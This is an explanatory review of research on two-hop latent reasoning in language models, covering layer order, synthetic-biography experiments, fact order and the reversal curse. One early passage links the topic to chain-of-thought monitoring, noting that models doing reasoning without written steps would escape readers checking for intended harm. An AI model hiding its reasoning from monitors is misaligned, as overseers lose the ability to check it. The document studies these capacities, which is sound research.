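# Whether language models can combine two facts learned in pretraining without writing out the steps

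## What it means to combine two stored facts

A large language model is a program that continues text. During pretraining, the first and longest stage of its training, it learns many facts from a very large collection of documents and stores them in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. These are stored facts, as opposed to facts that a user supplies in the prompt. Language models repeat stored facts well one at a time, but they are much less reliable when they have to combine two of them without writing out the steps. For example, a model may have stored that a certain person works for Meta and that Meta has its headquarters in Menlo Park, and still give the wrong city when someone asks where the person's employer has its headquarters. If it writes "Meta" first, it will usually get the city right.

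### How a model answers from its weights

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or special characters, and it produces new tokens one at a time. Nearly all current models use a design called the transformer, which has two main parts (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*). Attention layers move information between token positions, so the computation at the word "employer" can use a name earlier in the question. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers process each position separately. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) cites earlier research suggesting that facts are stored mostly in the MLP layers, with each fact in a few neighbouring layers.

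An attention layer and an MLP layer together make up a block, which most people call a layer. Llama 3 8B, a small open model used in many of these experiments, has 32 layers, and Llama 3 70B has 80. At every token position, the model keeps a long list of numbers called the hidden state, and each layer in turn reads it and adds something to it. One run through all the layers is a forward pass, and it produces the next token. Each layer runs once per pass, always in the same order, so layer 10 runs before layer 20 and can't run again until the next pass.

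Then the model adds the new token to the text and runs again. The new token enters at the first layer, and this is the only way the early layers can use something the late layers worked out. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that attention can carry information forward to later positions but never down to an earlier layer, so a long enough series of reasoning steps has to pass through written tokens. They compare this writing to working memory.

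A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer, and a direct answer is one given without those steps. Some experiments place filler tokens, such as a count from 1 to 300, between the question and the answer. The filler gives the model more positions to compute at, but it doesn't state the intermediate fact, such as a person's employer, so it gives the early layers no new information.

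AI safety researchers care about this because a person or another program can read a model's written reasoning and check it for signs of intended harm. Korbak and colleagues distinguish between a model needing to write out its reasoning to succeed at a task and merely tending to do so, since a tendency could disappear. A question that requires two facts is about the smallest test of whether a model needs to write out its reasoning, although Balesni and colleagues warn that recalling trivia is rather different from planning to deceive someone.

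### Listing, chaining and computing

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, generated short biographies of 100,000 invented people to train models on. One of these people, Anya Briar Forger, was born in Princeton, New Jersey, studied communications at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and worked for Meta Platforms in Menlo Park, California. Her biography can illustrate at least three ways to ask a model for two facts at once.

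The simplest way to combine two stored facts is to list them. For example, a model might be asked which company Anya worked for and where she was born, and the right answer is "Meta Platforms; Princeton, NJ". This is dual retrieval, in which the model gives two stored facts about the same subject, one after the other. In single retrieval, it gives just one. Anya's employer doesn't determine her birthplace, so the model can look up each fact from her name alone.

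Chaining is different. In which city does Anya's employer have its headquarters? The question names Anya but leaves out Meta, and the model needs Meta to get to the city. This is a two-hop question, and Meta is its bridge entity, the unnamed thing that links the two facts. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, state the rule behind such questions formally. Write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object. Then for any entities h, b and t and any relations r₁ and r₂,

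(h, r₁, b) and (b, r₂, t) together imply (h, r₁, r₂, t).

Here h is Anya, r₁ is "employer", b is Meta, r₂ is "city of headquarters" and t is Menlo Park. The object of the first fact has to become the subject of the second. A model that answers with a chain of thought writes b out, while a model that answers directly has to represent b in its hidden states or reach t some other way.

The last kind of question requires the model to compute a value that neither fact contains. Suppose the training text had also mentioned that Anya is 30 and that another invented person, Sabrina Eugeo Zuberg, is 41. The model is asked for the sum of their ages, which is 71. The question names both women, so there is no bridge entity and neither lookup depends on the other. The model can look up both ages in the same layers, and only the addition has to come afterwards.

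Adding should therefore be easier than chaining, and Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, found that it is, though by less than he had expected. Wang and colleagues found a related difference in small transformers they trained from scratch. The models learned to compare two facts even when each had appeared only on its own in training, but they never learned to chain such facts. However, Allen-Zhu and Li's models struggled to give direct answers even to questions that require one small operation on a single stored fact, such as whether Anya was born in an even-numbered month.

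### Why the order of a question matters

Dual retrieval is mostly the easy case, although the model writes down its first answer before it starts on the second.

When asked "Which company and where did Anya work for?", the model first writes "Meta Platforms". Those words are part of the input on the next forward pass, so the model can get from Meta to Menlo Park in one step. The first half of the answer serves as a chain of thought, although nobody asked for one. If the question asks for the city and then the company, the model must write "Menlo Park" before "Meta" appears in the text. If it has stored the city as a fact about Anya, the model can recall it directly. If it has stored the city as something that follows from the company, asking for the city is a two-hop question that the model must answer without writing the company first.

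Allen-Zhu and Li tested models trained on biographies that always gave the company before the city. The models were nearly perfect when asked to give the company first, but far less accurate when asked to give the city first. This difference could come from the causal link between the facts, since the employer determines the city, or from their order in the training text. In either case, the result shows that a model can produce both facts and still fail to produce them in the required order.

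### The layer-order argument

There is a simple reason to expect direct answers to two-hop questions to fail often. The first lookup has to finish in an earlier layer than the one that holds the second fact, an argument that Balesni and colleagues set out most fully. Suppose a model stores Anya's employer around layer 20 and the location of Meta's headquarters around layer 10. It can answer a question about either fact alone. But when it is asked for the city of Anya's employer, "Meta" doesn't appear in its hidden states until around layer 20. Layer 10 has already run by then, so the model can't use the headquarters fact stored there. If the employer were stored around layer 10 and the headquarters around layer 20, the model could answer the same question.

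The argument also implies a rough accuracy for two-hop questions. If training scattered facts evenly over the layers, any two would be in the right order about half the time. A model with no other difficulty should then answer around 50% of the questions correctly, and probably more, because it may have stored some facts in several places. Balesni and colleagues taught invented facts to four models, including Llama 3 8B, but the models' direct answers were no better than chance, far below 50%. They then tried to force the right order in Llama 3 8B by training the first facts into layers 0 to 12 only and the second facts into layers 12 to 24 only, but direct answers still failed. At least for newly taught facts, the right order is necessary but not enough.

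Facts probably aren't spread evenly across layers, either. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) looked for the bridge entity inside six open models as they completed prompts like "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". When the 40-layer LLaMA 2 13B answered correctly, John Lennon first became readable at about layer 8 on average, and Yoko Ono at about layer 17. The first lookup therefore tends to happen early, and a model more likely fails because the later layers, which have to do the second lookup, don't hold the second fact. To test this, they copied a hidden state from a late layer into an earlier one, so that the model could use the earlier layers again. For up to 66% of the questions that a model had got wrong, some choice of layers produced the right answer. That figure is a ceiling, since it counts a question as fixed if any pair of layers worked, but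 it is hard to explain unless the missing fact was often stored in an earlier layer.

Wang and colleagues explain why the later layers of their small models can lack the second fact. The layers don't share a store of facts. A fact learned on its own goes into the earlier layers, and the model needs another copy in the later layers to use it as the second step of a chain. Training creates that copy only for facts that also appear as a second step in the training examples. In Anya's case, if a model's training data gave the location of Meta's headquarters only as a plain statement about Meta, nothing in training would have created the copy needed for the two-hop question.

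In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a similar eight-layer model and reached a compatible conclusion. For facts the model had seen only singly, its upper layers had learned to do little besides turn a finished answer into output. When they changed the design so that hidden states went through the same layers twice, the model did much better on the two-hop questions it had been failing. This is consistent with the layer-order argument, because a second pass lets the early layers use the intermediate answer, as writing "Meta" does, without the model having to write it out.

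In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, Shi (2026) inserted a model's own representation of the correct bridge entity at different depths and found that the second lookup starts to use it in the middle layers. If the entity arrives after that point, the second lookup can't use it.

### What right and wrong answers can show

A correct direct answer doesn't prove that a model combined two facts. Anya's biography contains the sentence "She was employed in Menlo Park, CA", so a model that has read it could name the city without using any fact about Meta. This would be a shortcut, a way to reach the right answer without using both facts. Some shortcuts rely on a memorised pairing, as this one does, and others on guessing a common answer. For example, a model that answers "San Francisco" for everyone who works in technology will sometimes be right. Researchers who invent the people in a test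 can leave out sentences that give the answer away. They can't do this for real people, and searching a whole pretraining collection for every such sentence is close to hopeless, so tests on real facts need special methods to screen out shortcuts.

A model can also use a shortcut and real chaining together. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found one path from Dallas to Texas to Austin and a more direct path from Dallas to Austin. When they swapped the internal features for Texas with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento", so the middle step affected the answer.

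Wrong answers are also hard to interpret. The model may never have learned one of the two facts, so careful experimenters first ask for each fact separately. Even when a model passes that check, the form in which it learned a fact may cause the error. Shi taught models new facts by fine-tuning, a shorter round of further training on a finished model. The models could then repeat a new fact 97 to 100% of the time, but they correctly answered only about 30% of the two-hop questions in which it was the first step. One model already had the ability to take the second step, since replacing the hidden state at the bridge with the model's own representation of the right entity raised its accuracy on fill-in-the-blank questions from under 30% to about 55% without further training.

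Balesni and colleagues were similarly surprised to find that Llama 3 8B scored at chance when both facts came from fine-tuning, but about 20% when it already knew the second fact from pretraining. A failure may also just reflect the limits of models at the time. On Greenblatt's two-hop questions about real facts, GPT-4 got 9.7% right, while Gemini 3 Pro, in January 2026, got 60% with the help of filler tokens.

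Because a model's answers alone reveal little about whether it combined two facts, researchers have gathered four kinds of evidence. The first comes from pretraining small models on invented data. Researchers then know everything the model has read, but a model with 8 or 12 layers trained on made-up facts may not behave like a commercial one. The second comes from fine-tuning a full-sized model on invented facts, which rules out a memorised answer but has the problem that Shi describes. The third comes from testing public models on real facts. These are the systems people use, but nobody outside the developer knows what was in the training text. The fourth comes from inspecting a model's internals, which can show whether the bridge entity took part in producing an answer, at least where the tools work. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying account for about a quarter of the prompts they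 tried.

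## Pretraining experiments that ask for two facts at once

A researcher who trains a small model only on invented text can control how often each fact appears, how it is worded and which other facts appear next to it. Allen-Zhu and Li used this control to study dual retrieval, in which a model is asked for two facts at once, using the set of biographies that includes Anya Briar Forger's. Their models could usually give two facts about a person as easily as one, except when the two facts were the person's employer and the employer's city. This exception arose from how some models stored the city, and understanding it requires knowing what makes a single fact retrievable.

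### The invented biographies

Each of the 100,000 people has a unique name and six attributes: birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and the employer's city. A program picks the first five independently and at random from about 67,000 possible birth dates, 200 birth cities, 300 universities, 100 majors and 263 employers, so knowing Anya's degree doesn't help predict her employer. The employer's city depends on the employer, so everyone who works for Meta works in Menlo Park. New York has 13.7% of the employers, so a model that answers "New York, NY" for everyone gets about 13.7% of the cities right.

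A biography has six sentences, one per attribute, and the program writes each sentence from one of about 50 templates. Anya "had a professional role at Meta Platforms" in one wording and "developed her career at Meta Platforms" in another. In the basic version of the training text, each person has one biography, the six sentences always come in the same order, and the full name appears only at the start. Allen-Zhu and Li made 15 more versions using different combinations of three changes: writing two or five differently worded biographies per person, shuffling the sentences, and replacing every pronoun with the full name.

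They trained a separate model from scratch on each of the 16 versions, using only biographies. The models followed the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and had 12 layers and 124 million weights. On the basic version, training covered each biography about 540 times. Training lasted just as long on the other versions, so if a person had five biographies, each was used about a fifth as often.

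A model trained this way can only continue biographies, so Allen-Zhu and Li fine-tuned it to answer questions about half of the people. They then tested it on questions about the other half, whose biographies were also in the pretraining data. Without this split, a model could score well by memorising the answers from fine-tuning.

Their fine-tuning method was LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small correction on top of them. If W is one of the model's weight matrices, with d rows and k columns, LoRA replaces it with

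W′ = W + αAB,

where A has d rows and only r columns, B has r rows and k columns, and α is a fixed number. Because r is small, the correction has far fewer numbers to train than W does. Allen-Zhu and Li set r to 8 or 16 in the attention layers and kept the better of the two runs. They used 128 in the embedding layer, which turns tokens into the numbers that the first layer reads. Ordinary fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, generalised worse.

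### What makes one fact retrievable

After training on the basic version, the model could predict the attributes in the biographies with well over 99% accuracy. After fine-tuning, it correctly answered only 9.7% of single-fact questions about the held-out people, such as "Which company did Anya Briar Forger work for?" A model more than five times as large, trained for 1,350 passes, did no better. Evidently a model can memorise a biography word for word and still be unable to answer questions about it. When the training text instead contained five reworded and shuffled biographies per person, average accuracy on these questions rose to 96.6%.

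Allen-Zhu and Li used probes to look for the reason in a companion paper. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a fact off a model's hidden state. They placed probes at several points in a biography, starting soon after the person's name. In the basic version, probes predicted the employer with only about 2% accuracy until the word just before the employer, where accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. The model seemed to have learned something like "born on October 2, 1996, studied communications at MIT, and therefore works for Meta". That is enough to recite the biography, but not to answer a question that includes only the name. Accuracy was higher for the birth date than for the other attributes, at 33%, because the birth date came straight after the name in every biography.

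When the training data had five biographies of each person, reworded and with the facts in shuffled order, probes could read all six attributes almost perfectly as soon as the name had appeared. This makes sense because any of the six facts might come first, so the name is the only thing the model can always use to predict them, and training attaches each fact to it.

Shuffling sentences helped more than rewording them when each person had five biographies. Five reworded biographies in a fixed order gave 41%, while five shuffles of the same six sentences, with no rewording, gave 70%. A single shuffle gave 4.4%, worse than no shuffle, since each person still had only one biography and its sentences were no longer in the same order as everyone else's.

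Augmenting some people's biographies also improves accuracy on people whose biographies aren't augmented. Allen-Zhu and Li added another 100,000 people with five varied biographies each, and accuracy on people with a single shuffled biography rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. This is a good reason not to expect commercial models to fail as badly as the basic version did. Their training data describes many famous people in many forms, which probably improves how they store facts about everyone else.

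Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues later tracked an eight-layer model as it learned similar biographies (*How do language models learn facts?*, 2025). The model first learned only which answers were common overall. Its accuracy on particular people then stayed near zero for a long stretch, which lasted longer when there were more people. Only after that stretch did it learn which attributes belonged to whom.

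During the flat stretch, the attention layers were learning to attend to the person's name whenever the model had to predict an attribute. Zucchet and colleagues checked this by giving a new model the attention patterns of a trained one, and the flat stretch disappeared. They explain that until attention settles on the name, training updates are spread over irrelevant words. This fits the probe results, since in both cases a fact becomes retrievable once it is attached to the name.

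Zucchet and colleagues also found that fine-tuning a model on new people quickly damages its stored facts about the old ones, while fine-tuning on people from the pretraining text does not. Allen-Zhu and Li asked only about people the model had already been trained on, so this kind of forgetting is unlikely to explain the failures they reported.

Mixing questions into pretraining can also make facts retrievable, even without augmentation. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed in the questions about half of the people, the model scored 86.6% on the other half with only one biography per person in a fixed order. Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models*, compared mixed training with training on the biographies first. They used three existing open models of about 3 to 4 billion weights, fine-tuned on 10,000 invented people. The mixed models scored more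 than 38 percentage points higher, although both sets of models had learned the biographies. The biographies-first models predicted each attribute from all of the text before it, while the mixed models relied mainly on the name and the kind of attribute, which are what a question contains.

### The six dual questions

For dual retrieval, Allen-Zhu and Li took the 16 pretrained models and fine-tuned each one on questions that ask for two facts. The questions covered three pairs of attributes, each in both orders:

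- birth city and employer
- university and major
- employer and employer's city

The fine-tuning set also included two questions about part of a birth date, which test a different effect of order. As before, the model trained on questions about half of the people and answered questions about the rest.

The model trained on five reworded and shuffled biographies per person answered dual questions almost perfectly, as one would expect if each fact is linked to the person's name. So retrieving two facts together is easy when the model can easily retrieve each one alone.

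The gap between employer-first and city-first questions appeared with a different version of the text. This version also had five reworded biographies per person, with the full name in every sentence, but the sentences always came in the same order, so the employer always preceded the city. In slides for ICLR, a machine learning conference, Allen-Zhu and Li put the two figures at 98% and 5%. The slides don't name the version of the text behind these numbers, so the figures are best taken as a guide to the size of the gap.

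A model that always answered "New York" would get the city right 13.7% of the time, but the 5% score isn't directly comparable because a dual answer must also include the right employer. If that model then recalled the employer correctly, it would get about 13.7% of the dual questions right. If it instead guessed among the employers based in New York, it would get about 0.4%. The 5% score is between the two, so it isn't worse than guessing, but it suggests that these models often got the employer wrong as well, or that their cities were less accurate than a constant guess.

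### Why asking for the city first fails

The chain rule of probability, which splits the probability of a sequence into one factor per step, shows what each order demands of the model. Write n for the person's name, e for the employer and c for the city. If the employer comes first, the probability of the whole answer is

P(e, c | n) = P(e | n) × P(c | n, e).

The employer determines the city, so once e is known, the name gives no further information about it and the last factor is P(c | e). Every pass over a fixed-order biography trained the model on both steps.

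If the city comes first, the same rule gives

P(c, e | n) = P(c | n) × P(e | n, c).

Now the model has to produce the city from the name alone. If it has no direct link from Anya to Menlo Park, it has to go through the employers:

P(c | n) = Σ P(e′ | n) × P(c | e′),

where the sum runs over all 263 possible employers e′. For each employer, the model would multiply the probability that Anya works there by the probability that this employer is in Menlo Park, and then add up the results.

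The arithmetic is easy if the model is certain that Anya works for Meta, because 262 of the terms are then zero and the sum reduces to P(Menlo Park | Meta). The hard part is that the model still has to answer a two-hop question without writing out the steps.

Pretraining on fixed-order text gives the model almost no training signal for linking a person's name directly to a city. At each position, the loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. When the model predicts the city, the employer is already in the text, so it can make the loss almost zero by learning 263 pairs of employer and city. It sees each pair very often, because there are about 380 people per employer. Linking cities to names would take 100,000 separate associations, and the model gets almost no training signal to learn them once the loss is close to zero. Allen-Zhu and Li also conclude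 in their companion paper that when the employer comes earlier, the model ties the city to the employer and not to the person.

Fine-tuning could have fixed this. It included city-first questions about 50,000 people, or roughly 190 per employer, which seems like plenty to learn the rule "find the employer, then give its city". The model could have applied that rule to the other half of the people, but it mostly didn't.

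In the fixed-order text with full names, a probe placed soon after the name predicted the first token of the employer with 98.1% accuracy, but the first token of the city with only 58.8%. Accuracy for the city rose to 72.0% at the word just before the employer, and to 99.9% once the employer had appeared in the text.

Even 58.8% probably overstates what the model had computed. If the hidden state contains the employer, training can teach the probe some of the employer–city pairs, so the probe does part of the second step itself. Many cities also share a first token, such as "San" or "New". These effects don't as easily explain the jump to 99.9%. A probe could already recover the employer almost perfectly just before it appeared, so the main change was that the word was now part of the model's input.

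### Separating the causal link from the positional link

In the fixed-order text, the employer and the city are linked causally and also by position, because the employer always comes first. Allen-Zhu and Li's other versions of the text make it possible to separate the two links.

Shuffling the sentences removes the positional link and leaves the causal one in place. Meta is still in Menlo Park, but the city now comes before the employer in about half of the biographies. If a person has five independently shuffled biographies, there is about a 97% chance that the city comes first in at least one. When the city comes first, the model has to learn it from the name, because the employer hasn't appeared yet. Shuffling made the failure disappear, so the causal link alone can't produce it.

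The university and the major show the effect of position when neither fact influences the other. In fixed-order text the university always comes before the major, but the program picked the two independently, so knowing that Anya went to MIT doesn't help predict that she studied communications. The table gives single-retrieval accuracy for the later fact in each pair, for models trained on five reworded biographies per person with the full name in every sentence.

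| Fact | Sentences in fixed order | Sentences shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Major (university comes earlier but doesn't fix it) | about 96% | about 98% |
| Employer's city (employer comes earlier and fixes it) | about 27% | about 99% |

The models failed when a fact always came after another fact that determined it. They had no trouble when only one of these conditions held, whether the fact always came second or another fact determined it.

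Repeating the full name also helped some facts much more than others. With five fixed-order biographies that gave the name only at the start, models retrieved the major about 44% of the time, the employer about 10% and the city about 14%, the same as always answering "New York". Putting the name in every sentence raised the major to about 96% and the employer to about 92%, but the city only to about 27%. A sentence like "Anya Briar Forger was employed in Menlo Park, CA" puts the name close to the city, but the name added little to the prediction because the model could already predict the city from "Meta Platforms", which came just before.

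Position can still matter, however. Allen-Zhu and Li built another set of biographies in which three pairs of sentences kept a fixed internal order while the pairs moved around. Birth date always came before birth city, university before major, and employer before employer's city. In all three pairs, probes read the second fact much better after the first had appeared, even where the two facts had been chosen independently. More varied biographies weakened this dependence without removing it. These biographies gave the full name only once, the same condition under which fixed-order models did badly on majors. A model seems to rely on whatever reliably comes earlier when the name is far away, and to keep relying on an earlier fact that determines the later one even when the name is close.

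### Whether the failure shows a need for written steps

In the first version of their paper, from September 2023, Allen-Zhu and Li reported the employer and city result but didn't count it as evidence about chain of thought. They wrote that accuracy on dual questions depends largely on how well the model can retrieve each fact alone. In the second version, and in the extended abstract they published at ICLR in 2025, they called the result "preliminary evidence" that a model needs to write out its steps, because it must state the employer before it can give the city.

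The earlier and simpler account explains much of the result. The model that failed on city-first questions also got the city right only about 27% of the time when asked for the city alone, and it can hardly do better on a dual question that starts with the city. The failure already appears in "Where did Anya Briar Forger work?", so it doesn't come from having to give two facts. That question looks like single retrieval, but this model needs two hops to answer it.

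However, the simpler account doesn't explain the results for the other order. If dual accuracy just followed from the two single accuracies, it would be about 25% in either order (92% for the employer times 27% for the city), but the model was nearly perfect with the employer first. The same model could reliably give the city after writing the employer, and usually couldn't otherwise. This is fairly strong evidence that writing the employer helped, and the probe results also support that conclusion.

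The fixed-order model could give a person's major about 96% of the time without first writing the university, even though every major it had read came after a university. Models do sometimes struggle to skip ahead in a familiar sequence, as when they can give a full birth date but not the year alone. But the results for majors show that this difficulty can't fully explain the model's failures here.

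The authors' later interpretation is therefore right about this model, at least after the amount of fine-tuning they gave it, but too broad as a claim about all models. Whether a model needs to write the employer first depends on how it stored the city, and shuffling the sentences was enough to change that. Shuffling gave the model a second, direct copy of the answer rather than teaching it to chain two facts.

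A correct city-first answer is therefore not evidence of chaining. Allen-Zhu and Li have stronger evidence about written steps from other tasks, such as judging whether a birth month is even or ranking two majors.

### Larger data and other model designs

Allen-Zhu and Li repeated the dual questions in several other settings and report the same results throughout. They trained 12-layer models with the design of Llama, Meta's family of open models, on the same 16 versions of the text. They also used biographies that an actual Llama model had written in freer prose. Then they increased the number of people to 1, 2 and 5 million and trained models up to 5.5 times as large, using the GPT-2 design and scaled-down versions of the Llama and Mistral designs. Mistral is another family of open models.

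Allen-Zhu and Li's largest runs, with 5 million people, show that dual retrieval stays easy across three model designs when the text is varied. These runs could not test for the city-first failure. Their text was reworded and shuffled as much as the templates allowed, so the employer had no fixed place before the city. The evidence for the failure comes from small GPT-2 and Llama models trained on fixed-order biographies of 100,000 people. The failure is probably not specific to one architecture, since the explanation for it depends on next-token training and not on any detail of GPT-2.

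Allen-Zhu and Li tested GPT-4 and other public models on classification, comparison and reversed questions, but not on the dual questions. Web text about well-known people is close to shuffled, with the employer before the city on one page and after it on another, so a large model has probably stored both facts under the person's name. The order effect seems more likely for obscure people who appear in only a few documents with the same layout, such as a staff directory that always lists the company before the office.

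## Other ways in which order limits recall

Language models recall facts most reliably in the order their training text gave them, and they can fail on the same facts in another order. The failure on city-first questions is one example. Such failures can also occur within a single fact, such as a date, and are most severe when a question gives the end of a training sentence and asks for its beginning.

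### Part of a birth date

Allen-Zhu and Li also tested what they call partial retrieval by asking their models for only a person's birth year. The models gave full birth dates, such as "October 2, 1996", with about 100% accuracy, but gave the right year only about 20% of the time when asked for it alone. The biographies always used the American date format, so the year came after the month and day. Shuffling can't change that order because it only moves whole sentences.

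Models seem to recall the later parts of a birth date less accurately. Those trained on reworded and shuffled biographies could give nearly every birth month, but only 82.3% of the days of the month and 20% of the years. A blind guess among the 200 possible years would be right 0.5% of the time, so the models could recall some years without first writing the month and day. Fine-tuning on questions about 50,000 people didn't teach them to do this reliably.

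This complicates the earlier comparison between cities and majors. The month and day don't determine the year, just as the university doesn't determine the major, yet the models could give the major without first giving the university and mostly couldn't give the year without first giving the month and day. This may be because only a comma ever separates the day from the year, while the university and the major appear in separate sentences with many wordings. When two pieces of text always appear side by side, position alone may be enough to keep a model from recalling the second without the first.

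The score also depends on the tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens. GPT-2's tokeniser turns "1996" into one token, while the Llama and Mistral tokenisers split it into four. Allen-Zhu and Li say this accounts for some of the differences between their models on partial questions. A model with GPT-2's tokeniser produces the whole year in one forward pass. A Llama model predicts one digit at a time and can use the earlier digits, but all four predictions must be correct. This makes it hard to compare birth-year scores across model families.

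### Questions that run backwards

A question might list Anya's birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and employer's city, and ask for her name. Allen-Zhu and Li call this inverse search. They fine-tuned models on ten versions of the question, which gave from one to all six attributes and asked for either the first name or the full name. Accuracy on held-out people was close to zero for every version. It stayed close to zero when they mixed the questions into pretraining, and when they used larger models and data on 5 million people.

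Some of these questions have more than one right answer because people can share a birth date, but this can't explain the result. If 100,000 people are spread at random over 67,200 dates, about 52,000 dates will belong to at least one person. A model that learned one name for each of those dates would get about 52% of the date-only questions right.

Putting the full name in every sentence of a biography didn't improve accuracy on inverse search either, even though the name then also appears after several attributes. The model can copy the name from the first sentence, so training does little to teach it to infer the name from the attributes. Cities raised the same problem, because the model could predict them from the employer. Accuracy improved only when Allen-Zhu and Li moved the first appearance of the name after some of the attributes.

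Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, concurrently found the same failure in models that had already had ordinary pretraining. They fine-tuned GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights, on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", with 30 paraphrases of each. The name always came first for some facts, and the description always came first for others. After description-first training, the model named the person from the description 96.7% of the time but gave the description from the name only 0.1% of the time. After name-first training, it scored 50.0% in the trained direction and 0.0% in reverse.

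GPT-3 gave the correct name no more probability than a random name from the same data. Training on other facts in both orders, so that the model could learn that such sentences are reversible, made no difference. However, models easily reversed a fact when it was in the prompt, so the problem is recalling stored facts rather than the logic.

Berglund and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to name parents of real celebrities, such as Tom Cruise's mother, and it succeeded 79% of the time. When they asked for the child of each parent it had named, GPT-4 gave the right celebrity for only 33%, even though they counted a question as correct if any of ten tries succeeded. GPT-4 had already supplied these facts in the other direction, so missing knowledge doesn't explain the failures.

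Allen-Zhu and Li tested GPT-4 in 2023 on text that people know by heart or can easily look up:

| What GPT-4 had to give | Forward | Backward |
|---|---|---|
| The next or preceding sentence of *Pride and Prejudice* | 65.9% | 0.8% |
| The next or preceding line of a famous Chinese poem | 66.5% | 7.3% |
| The last or first character of a four-character Chinese idiom | 90.6% | 17.6% |
| A celebrity's birth date from the name, or the name from the birth date, birthplace and occupation | 99% | 42% |

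Few people could give the preceding sentence of a novel, so the result in the first row is less serious than it looks. The idioms are a fairer test, since many Chinese school leavers could fill in either character. The gap is probably smaller for celebrities because web pages in the training data sometimes mention a birth date before a name, whereas nearly every copy of *Pride and Prejudice* has its sentences in the same order.

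### What newer models score

In the 2025 version of their paper, Allen-Zhu and Li report that the same kinds of failure persisted in Gemini 2.0 and in Claude 3.5 and 3.7, though they give no scores for these models. In *Large Language Diffusion Models* (2025), Nie, Zhu and colleagues repeated the poem test with 496 pairs of lines. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o gave the next line 82.7% of the time and the preceding line 34.3%. Its score for preceding lines was well above GPT-4's 7.3% on backward questions, but still nearly 50 points below its score for next lines.

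The gap is much smaller on ordinary facts. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original passage up to the missing word. They then asked a direct question, whose answer was the second entity in the passage, and a reverse question, whose answer was the first. Without reasoning before it answered, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it had stored when asked directly and 74% when asked in reverse. Twelve of the 13 models did worse on the reverse questions.

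When GPT-5 could reason before answering, the gap shrank from 9 points to 2. This is a little surprising, because none of these questions requires a second fact. An older example suggests one way written steps can help. GPT-4 could find the Bible verse before a given one by writing down the given verse's number, subtracting one, and reciting the verse with the new number. This works because verse numbers appear both before and after verses in web text, so the model never has to recall anything backwards.

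The 9-point gap shouldn't be read as a new score on the Austen test, because many Wikipedia facts, unlike the sentences of a novel, also appear elsewhere on the web in other orders. A reverse question may therefore simply match something in the training text. Calderon and colleagues do show that order still matters for the kind of fact people usually ask about, though less than it does for a novel's sentences.

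### Learning one order of prediction

Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *The Factorization Curse*, trace these failures to what next-token training asks of a model. Take a text of two tokens, x₁ followed by x₂. The chain rule gives two ways to write the probability of the pair:

P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) = P(x₂) × P(x₁ | x₂).

Each side is one factorisation of that probability. The two sides are equal for true probabilities, but not necessarily for a model's predictions. Left-to-right training fits only the predictions on the left side. A model can get those exactly right and still be useless at predicting x₁ from x₂, because nothing in training forces its predictions in the two directions to agree. A text of D tokens has D! factorisations (D × (D − 1) × … × 1), one for each order in which a model could predict the tokens, and left-to-right training fits one of them.

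*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves a similar point for a simplified transformer.

Under the assumptions of that paper's theorem, if a model is trained only on forward facts, the weights it would need to store the reverse facts stay at zero, so it scores the right answer no higher than a wrong one.

The factorisation account applies to all three failures in the biographies. Finding a name from attributes (inverse search) requires P(name | attributes), but training fits P(attributes | name). Giving the birth year alone requires P(year | name), but training fits P(year | name, month, day). Giving the city before the employer requires P(city | name), but fixed-order text trains the model to predict the city from context that already includes the employer.

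However, this account doesn't settle which untrained predictions will fail. Fixed-order text never trained the models to predict a major without first seeing the university either, yet they usually could. Left-to-right training doesn't ensure that such predictions work. Whether they do depends on what the model relied on for the predictions it was trained to make. The models relied on the person's name to predict majors but on the employer to predict cities.

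### Which entity the question starts from

The order in which training text states the parts of a fact also affects questions that seem to have no direction, such as multiple-choice questions. Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned chat models on Berglund and colleagues' invented celebrities and added four-option multiple-choice questions to the tests. After training on sentences that put the name first, Llama 2 13B could almost never produce a name from a description, but it picked the right name from the options 70% of the time. After training on sentences that put the description first, it could produce the name easily but picked the right option only 28% of the time, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

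A model can answer a question correctly without options, yet fail when the right answer is listed among several. To find out why, Lin and colleagues told the models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing. The models began that fact with a person's name in 70 to 100% of cases, even when the question began with a description. In one example the right answer was Uriah Hawthorne, but the model wrote that Xavier Pendleton, another option, had composed the symphony the question asked about, and chose him. The models seem to start from the names they are given and recall what they can about each. This works only if the name came before the description in the training text.

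This could also explain a result from Calderon and colleagues, whose models did no worse on reverse questions than on direct ones in multiple choice. They conclude that the models hold the association in both directions and only have trouble recalling it. But given a list of options, a model can check each one with a forward question, so it can succeed without a backward association.

The order in which a fact is stated also matters for two-hop questions, because the second lookup has to start from the bridge entity. A model that had only ever read that Menlo Park is home to Meta might be unable to recall Menlo Park when given Meta. It would then fail a two-hop question that depends on that step, even if it were able to combine two facts.

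### Remedies

Shuffling the sentences is the simplest remedy, and it fixed city-first questions in Allen-Zhu and Li's tests. It does not help with inverse search if the name still comes first.

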